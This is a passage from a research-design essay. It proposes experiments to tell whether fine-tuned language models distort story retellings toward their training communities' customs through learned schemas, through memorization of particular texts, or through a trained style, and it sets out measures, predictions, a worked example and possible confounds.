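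$$\log_2(2 \times 10^6) \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

The grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits. Any greater saving on a training sentence has to come from memory of that sentence.

Early in training, all three models approached this saving at the same pace on training sentences and on unseen grammatical sentences. Later, the largest model went well past it on the training sentences and became much worse on the unseen ones, while the smallest stayed close to it. Wang and colleagues contrast this result with a theory in which models memorize until their capacity is full and only then generalize.

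Their networks were tiny and were trained from scratch on about 128 passes through the data. A pretrained model already contains a good deal of information about weddings, so the order could differ. But the idea still applies if the investigators hold out 200 texts from each community. If copy A starts changing stories toward A while it still predicts the held-out texts as well as its training texts, that would favour a schema. If the changes begin only after it predicts the training texts better than the held-out ones, memorization becomes more likely.

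### The test stories

The experiment would use 60 new stories about an unnamed people, each with ten stated customs and two gaps where a custom would normally appear. Twenty stories would contain two of A's customs and eight of B's, twenty would contain five of each, and twenty would contain eight of A's and two of B's. Across all the stories, 300 of the stated customs would be A's and 300 would be B's.

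Unfamiliarity then depends on the copy, since a story with eight of B's customs is unfamiliar to copy A and familiar to copy B. The stories should be equally coherent at every level, because a muddled plot could cause errors in any copy. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, a study of how people recall stories, treats coherence and familiarity as separate influences on how well a story fits a person's schemas.

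If copy A changes 30% of the customs that conflict with its training, it will change 2.4 of the eight in the strangest stories and 0.6 of the two in the most familiar, so the count quadruples while the percentage stays the same. The percentage could even be lower in the strangest stories if eight foreign customs lead the model to treat the story as being about a different people.

In one test, each copy would retell each story with the story in its prompt. In the other, the investigators would duplicate each copy, train the duplicate briefly on all 60 stories, and ask it for each story by title. Using duplicates keeps this extra training from affecting the first test. Because the customs and the stories are the same in both tests, comparing the results isolates the effect of an imperfect record.

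Half of the prompts would ask for a retelling in the model's own words, and half would ask for an accurate retelling with no additions or changes. Fewer errors under the strict prompts would be consistent with all three accounts. But if copies A and B still err in opposite directions under those prompts, freedom to embellish can't be the whole explanation.

**Removing the nearest texts.** For each test story, the investigators would plant five texts with closely matching plots among the 3,000 training texts, and one in the set of 100. Every planted text would also contain an odd, harmless detail, such as a blue door. If copy A's retelling has both the youngest heir and the blue door, copy A probably took both from that text.

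They would then retrain the copies, replacing the planted texts with others that show the same customs in quite different plots. This keeps the amount of training and the frequency of each custom constant. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran many experiments within a single model's training, used a similar replacement to remove every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorized sequences.

Its efficient design is also worth borrowing. One copy of the model could be retrained without the planted texts for half of the stories, keeping those for the other half as a control. A second copy would be retrained with the halves reversed.

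Removing exact matches would not be enough. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected sequences that their models could complete word for word, removed them from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences, many because near-duplicates or shorter overlaps remained in the data, and others because the text was predictable, such as counting. When the researchers also removed text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. An investigator who left near-duplicates in place could easily mistake recall of stored text for reconstruction from a schema.

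But removing every text about inheritance would also remove the schema, so the replacements must show the same customs, and the investigators should check that no other training text happens to share a test story's plot.

The main comparison requires 14 training runs: six original copies, and two retrained versions of copies A and B for each size of training set. Swapping all the customs between the communities and repeating everything with a second random seed brings the total to 56. In *Memory Dial*, one run of a model with 1.1 billion weights took four to six hours on a single high-end processor. At that rate, the 56 runs would take roughly 220 to 340 processor-hours, excluding post-training. Models of that size may retell stories badly, so it would be sensible to treat this as a pilot and repeat the main comparison on a model of about 8 billion weights, the largest size Kirchenbauer and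 colleagues used.

### What to measure

People who don't know which copy wrote a retelling would mark each stated custom as kept, omitted, changed to A's, changed to B's or changed to something else. The main measure is

$$\text{lean} = \frac{\text{B's customs changed to A's}}{\text{B's customs in the stories}} - \frac{\text{A's customs changed to B's}}{\text{A's customs in the stories}}$$

A positive lean means the copy changes stories toward A. The two fractions should also appear separately, because a copy that makes 30% of the possible changes in each direction has no lean and is just unreliable.

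Another useful measure is the share of all altered details that match each community. If copy A alters 150 details and 90 of them now match community A, that community's customs could account for up to 60% of the distortion. Gaps should be counted separately.

To test for copied wording, the investigators would find the longest run of words that a retelling shares with any text its copy trained on, leaving out runs that also occur in the source. They would do the same with an equal number of reserve texts to measure how much overlap arises by chance. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a suite of models for studying memorization, suggests a further test. It inserted one of two paraphrases into the training data and checked whether the model gave that version a higher probability than the other. If copy A can state that the youngest child inherits but gives the sentence it trained on no higher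 probability than a paraphrase, it has kept the custom without the wording.

The investigators would also compute a prior-aware ratio for each added phrase, the test that Tiwari and colleagues use to tell stored passages from common phrases. They would draw the other prefixes from similar scenes in the reserve texts. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the standard error of an average over $c$ random prefixes is at most $1/(2\sqrt{c})$. With 10,000 prefixes, that limit is 0.005, which is too loose to be useful for a rare phrase whose average probability might be 0.0001. The investigators should therefore estimate the error from the spread of their own data.

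Embedding similarity shouldn't be the main measure. Embeddings distinguish topics such as football and medicine well enough, but they would be a poor way to check a detail such as who inherited a mill. "The youngest daughter got the mill" and "the eldest daughter got the mill" will probably have very similar embeddings, although they follow opposite customs. Spens and Burgess even used embeddings to mark quiz answers, counting an answer as correct if it was closer to the right answer than to two wrong ones. A retelling can also move closer to a community's texts because it copies a passage, adopts the prose style or mentions more weddings.

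### What each account predicts

In the table, "single-text memorization" means that a change depends on one or a few stored texts.

| Comparison | Schema | Single-text memorization | Trained style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A and B retell the same story | They err in opposite directions | They err in opposite directions, mostly in stories with a close match | They make the same changes |
| Shuffled copy | No lean | No overall lean, but each change follows the custom in the closest text | The same changes as in copies A and B |
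| Nearest texts replaced | Almost no effect | A steep fall, and the blue doors disappear | No effect |
| Many distinct texts or few repeated ones | Distinct texts spread the customs to more kinds of scene | Repeated texts cause more changes and longer shared runs of words | Little difference |
| More unfamiliar customs | More changes, at a similar or lower rate per custom | Changes depend on the closest text, not on the number of strange customs | Changes depend on how harsh a custom is |
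| Source learned, not in view | A larger lean in the same direction | More copied wording | The same manner in both |
| Instruction to be accurate | Fewer changes in the same direction | Fewer changes, still with copied wording | Depends on how the instruction affects the manner |
| Before and after post-training | The lean exists before | The lean exists before | The changes appear after |

The shuffled copy helps separate the schema account from the memorization account. Copies A and B can err in opposite directions under both accounts, because every text that copy A might reproduce follows A's customs. The shuffled set has no consistent customs from which a schema could form. For example, one planted text may give the mill to the youngest child and another may give it to the eldest. If the shuffled copy's retellings follow whichever text is closest, it is using particular texts.

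The investigators should also publish their thresholds before training. A reasonable rule would be based on how much more often copy A makes changes toward A than the shuffled copy does. If at least 80% of that excess remains after the investigators replace the nearest texts, the result counts as evidence for the schema account. If less than a third remains, it counts as evidence for single-text memorization. Anything in between would count as a mixture.

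### A worked example

Suppose the copies have read the 3,000 distinct texts and learned the test stories, and they now retell them from memory with these results.

| Copy | B's customs changed to A's | A's customs changed to B's | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 300 (30%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | +28 points |
| B | 6 of 300 (2%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | −28 points |
| Shuffled | 15 of 300 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 0 |

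Trained style can't explain the opposite leans, but it could explain some of the other changes. If all three copies turned a fifth of the harsh customs into mild ones, this would add to both columns, because the coin toss gave some mild customs to each community.

If the schema account is right, copy A should still change about 30% of B's customs to A's after it is retrained without the nearest texts, perhaps 87 of the 300. If single-text memorization is the cause, the figure should fall close to the shuffled copy's 5%, perhaps to 21 of the 300.

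A result of 54 changes, or 18%, would indicate a mixture. The shuffled copy makes 15 such changes without any consistent customs, which leaves 75 of the original copy's 90 to explain. Replacing the nearest texts would have removed 36 of those 75, so a little under half would depend on those texts.

The sample is large enough to distinguish 30% from 7%, but not to show that nothing changed. If all 300 details were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 30% and 29% would be about 7 points. But details in the same story tend to go wrong together, so the true margin is probably wider, and the investigators should calculate it by resampling whole stories.

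The effect could be far smaller when the source is in view. If copy A changed 3% of the details and the shuffled copy changed 1%, that would be nine details against three, too few to trust. The investigators would need several hundred stories or would have to rely on the gaps.

### What could mislead

**Overlap with pretraining.** The communities are invented, but their customs can't be entirely new. Some real societies have favoured the youngest heir, for example, and the pretraining data will have included descriptions of them. Testing the starting model shows which options it already favours, and swapping the customs between the communities shows whether the trained model's preference follows the training texts. The investigators should run these checks on the model they will train. *FictionalQA* tested whether GPT-4o could answer the questions without the documents, but trained Llama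 and Gemma models.

A model judge may share the biases of the model it grades. GPT-4o wrote the *FictionalQA* documents and questions and also graded its own answers. A judge biased toward inheritance by the eldest child might overlook a retelling that changes the heir to the eldest. Suppose a copy makes 20% of the possible changes in each direction, and the judge catches 95% of the changes toward A's customs but only 80% of those toward B's. The results will show 19% and 16%, a false lean of 3 points toward A. If there are too many retellings for people to mark, the investigators should first test the model judge on retellings with known changes in both directions, and correct for the changes it misses.

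Coin tosses produce communities whose customs are unrelated to each other. In a real community, the rule about who inherits may be connected with who looks after the parents, so a reader who knows one can often guess the other. A model might learn connected customs more easily and apply them more widely, so this design may underestimate the effect of real texts. It also leaves out communities that shape a model through their judgements instead of their texts. To include them, the investigators could give copies of the model the same texts and have different raters choose between retellings.

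If hundreds of stored texts each contribute a little, as in Hintzman's model, replacing five of them will hardly matter. Finding no change would therefore rule out dependence on a few close texts, but not on many stored texts acting together. The investigators could replace 50 or 500 texts per story, but they would eventually remove most of what the copy had read about the custom, and both explanations predict that the effect would then disappear. Beyond that point, they would have to examine the network itself, for example by looking for a single internal representation of A's rule of inheritance and disabling it.
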